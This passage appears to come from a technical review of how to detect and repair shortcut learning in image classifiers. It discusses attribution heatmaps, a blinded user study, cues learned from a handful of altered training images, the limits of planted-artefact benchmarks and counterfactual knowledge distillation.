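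The bottom row covers a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps wouldn't alert this user. Guided Backprop's heatmaps were highly similar across the two networks, so the conclusion follows for that method. The other three methods' heatmaps were only weakly similar, but a real user has just one network and couldn't make the comparison. When the cue was a blurred background, all four methods did poorly even if the user knew about it.

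They also ran a blinded study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. With no explanation, the median rating for a classifier with a shortcut was 4. Among people who hadn't been warned about artefacts, the median was 3 with heatmaps, a ranking of influential training images, or scores for the importance of named concepts. These explanations raised some doubt but didn't lead people to reject the classifier. With the ranking, the median for a classifier without the shortcut was also 3. Among people who had been warned, the median was 2 only for those who saw the concept scores.

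*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective.

None of the methods in the blinded study compares units. The watermark test of the contrast score comes closest, but Bykov and colleagues knew about the watermarks beforehand. A blinded version would plant a cue in a few of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and give the ranked pairs to reviewers who don't know what the cue is.

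### Shortcuts from a handful of images

A planted cue usually appears in most or all of a class's training images, but a network can learn one from far fewer. Yang and colleagues added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, in three datasets with 50,000 or 60,000 training images each. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the network's predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1. With a strong pattern of random noise, one to three altered training images were enough for a significant increase. Small squares in a corner generally had less effect than noise across the whole picture.

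Ordinary test accuracy was almost no help in detecting reliance on the shortcut. On handwritten digits, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% for all the networks, whether they had trained on no altered images or on thousands.

To test natural cues, Yang and colleagues removed every training picture with a certain setting, such as autumn, from a collection of photographs, then put back ten, all of one class. In five of nine trials, the network became significantly more likely to assign other objects in that setting to that class. Ten pictures would hardly change a feature's average over a class, so a method that looks for prominent concepts would probably miss this cue. The ten pictures might appear among a unit's top-activating images, but only if someone searches the training set, since the test set may contain none. Adding noise to the inputs or penalising large weights reduced the effect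 of planted patterns but did not eliminate it.

### What planted artefacts leave untested

Most planted artefacts are easier to find than natural shortcuts because they have a fixed appearance, often a fixed position, and belong to one class. Natural shortcuts can vary from picture to picture, as a lake does, or affect every pixel, as a hospital's image processing does. A planted tag is also spurious by construction, whereas someone who finds a natural cue, such as red skin around a mole, must still decide whether it is spurious.

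The cut-offs used by Adebayo and colleagues also leave out moderate reliance. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the Chinese watermark raised ResNet-50's average probability of "carton" by only 7.6 percentage points. If about that share of the pictures switched to "carton", the network would count as normal for this cue. Success on models with more than 85% switching is weak evidence about cases like this.

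A "normal" network is normal only with respect to the artefacts in the test, so it may still use a real hospital marker that was already in the X-rays. If a detection method flags that marker, the benchmark could count a correct discovery as a mistake.

### What a successful repair proves

If removing a suspected shortcut improves the model on examples where the cue and label disagree, this is further evidence that the model relied on it. The strength of that evidence depends on how the shortcut is removed. Delzer and Bender compared five methods and found that those based on explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than the others, with *counterfactual knowledge distillation* the most consistent.

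This method generates counterfactual images from the training set and shows them to a teacher, who can be a human expert or a model without the bias. If the classifier's answer has changed but the teacher still sees the same class, the method adds the image to the training set with its original label. In the portrait example, a face that still isn't smiling but has a bolder watermark would become another training example of "not smiling". The classifier then trains on the enlarged set. The added images are mostly of the kind that was missing, so the method can work even if the original data contain no counterexamples. The share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as real changes of class also measures progress without requiring labels for the cue.

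Better accuracy after this repair is good evidence that the model relied on the watermark, if the added images differ from the originals only in the watermark. But the generator may have changed other things, and extra training images can help for unrelated reasons. Adding the same number of images with random changes would separate these explanations. Retraining on balanced groups is less specific, because balancing for one cue can also balance anything correlated with it, such as the boats and beaches that often appear with water.

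A repair should also not strengthen other shortcuts. When Li and colleagues trained a network to rely less on texture, it relied more on watermarks, which a test of texture alone would have missed.

A failed repair doesn't rule out that the model relies on the suspected shortcut. The method may have removed the wrong direction, or damaged useful features along with the shortcut. And if the validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images, choosing the repair's settings by average accuracy could easily favor settings that leave the shortcut in place.
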